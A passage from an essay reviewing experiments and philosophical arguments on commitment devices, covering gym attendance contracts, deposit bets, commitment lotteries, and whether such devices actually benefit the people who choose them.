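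Carrera and colleagues gave some members the 12-visit contract at random, mostly regardless of whether they had chosen it. The contract raised attendance by 3.5 visits among members who had wanted it and by 4.0 among those who had not, so those who wanted it did not respond more strongly. Of the members who took up a contract, 35% missed the target and lost the $80.

The researchers also offered the opposite contracts, which paid $80 only to members who visited fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted these. Nearly half of those who accepted a contract for at least a certain number of visits also accepted one for fewer than that number. Someone might have a reason to want fewer visits, but the same person can't need help both to reach 12 visits and to stay below 12.

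Errors of judgement could produce this pattern. Suppose each contract is really worth −$10 to everyone. Half the members see this correctly, while the other half misjudge each contract by $20, with equal chances of overvaluing or undervaluing it. The members who make errors accept each contract half the time, so a quarter of all members accept each one. But among those who accept the contract for more visits, half also accept the one for fewer. Errors that cancel out on average still create demand, because almost nobody would accept if they judged correctly.

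Some people may also accept commitments because of social pressure, agreeing to whatever a researcher offers them. People accept commitments more often when others will learn of their choice, which suggests that some hope to make a good impression. Misreading the contracts is a less likely explanation, because members who expected to visit often were more likely to accept contracts for more visits and less likely to accept contracts for fewer.

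These results don't show that everyone who accepted a contract had made a mistake. Just over half of those who chose a contract for more visits did not also choose its opposite. But even these members did not put a higher value on changing their future behaviour, as measured by what they would pay for incentives to exercise. In two of the three waves, the researchers told some members how often they had visited and that people at this gym tended to overestimate their visits. These members lowered their forecasts and became less likely to accept a contract, presumably because they now doubted that they would reach the target.

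Carrera and colleagues estimated that the members valued future benefits at 55% on average but expected to value them at 84%. From these figures, they calculated that people who accepted the contracts for 8, 12 and 16 visits lost the equivalent of about $8, $19 and $11 each, respectively. In a 2020 revision of the working paper, they explain that many people missed their targets, while others put off exercising and then crammed in visits at the end, when they would have done better to spread them out. The estimates depend on judging what is good for a person by her long-run preferences. They also count the forfeited $80 as a loss to the member. If the money's value to others is included, the contracts brought a modest overall gain. Offering everyone a simple payment for each visit would have brought a much larger gain for the same increase in attendance.

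### Own money, lasting effects and motivation

The gym members in that experiment risked money that the researchers had just offered them, and people accept such contracts more readily than ones that put their own savings at risk. In *Put a Bet on It*, Spika, Wickström Östervall and colleagues (2023) tested contracts in which people staked their own money, with 1,629 members of a large gym in Stockholm. Some members could set themselves a monthly target for one to four months, and some of these could also add a deposit of 10 to 1,000 kronor, which they would lose if they missed the target. Offering a contract with money at stake increased both monthly visits and the chance of meeting the target, which is good evidence that such an offer can change what people do. Whether the members were better off also depends on what those who failed lost.

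The effects of commitment devices can fade. *Commitment Lotteries Promote Physical Activity Among Overweight Adults* describes a trial of lotteries whose winners could claim the prize only if they had met their goal of two gym visits a week. Thirteen weekly draws made people more likely to meet the goal, but attendance fell afterwards. A further draw after 26 weeks partly prevented the decline. The smokers' deposits had a longer effect on some clients, though about half of those who passed the test at six months had failed by twelve.

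People may also use commitment devices to increase their motivation, even when they don't fear a failure of willpower. In the laboratory study *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants chose between small rewards and larger ones that required effort or waiting, and they could often commit to the larger reward in advance. They did so frequently, and it helped them. A model in which they committed to raise their motivation for the harder option fitted their choices better than one in which they committed to guard against a failure of willpower. If this also happens outside the laboratory, someone who signs a contract may be trying to make a plan more attractive without expecting to abandon it.

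### What counts as a gain, and for whom

Bryan and colleagues give an example of how a commitment device can harm its user even when it works. Before a ten-mile training session, a runner signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. If the penalty is too small to keep her running, she ends up like the clients who defaulted on their savings plans. But she may also run the whole way, which a trial measuring distance would count as a success, and still be worse off because she signed while comfortable at home and had forgotten how much running hurts.

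Strotz faced the same difficulty when he asked whether the earlier self's preferences should count or the later self's. Measuring behaviour in a trial can't answer that on its own. For smoking, the answer is fairly clear, since most smokers say they want to quit and quitting has large health benefits. It is less clear for a gym member who goes 12 times when she would have been content with eight.

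The trials support a limited defence of commitment for humans. Some people save or exercise more because of a device, and probably some quit smoking, so for them resolve alone was not enough. But wanting a device is weak evidence that a person needs it. Someone considering one would learn more from how often she has kept similar plans, whether the penalty would have stopped her when she gave in, and what she would lose if she fell ill.

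An idealised agent has none of the failings that these devices correct. In Laibson's example, even a free deadline would raise such an agent's average cost from $15 to $20, and the agent could calculate this without an experiment.

The trials also leave out the situations where such an agent has most reason to commit. Bryan and colleagues exclude commitments meant to influence other people, but the hitchhiker needs that kind of commitment because the driver tries to predict what he will do.

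Researchers could run an experiment in which passengers promise to pay drivers for lifts, and might find that those who keep their promises get more lifts and end up richer. Parfit and Gauthier would both have expected that result. They disagreed about whether paying is rational once the passenger has arrived, and data on who paid and who prospered would not resolve that disagreement.
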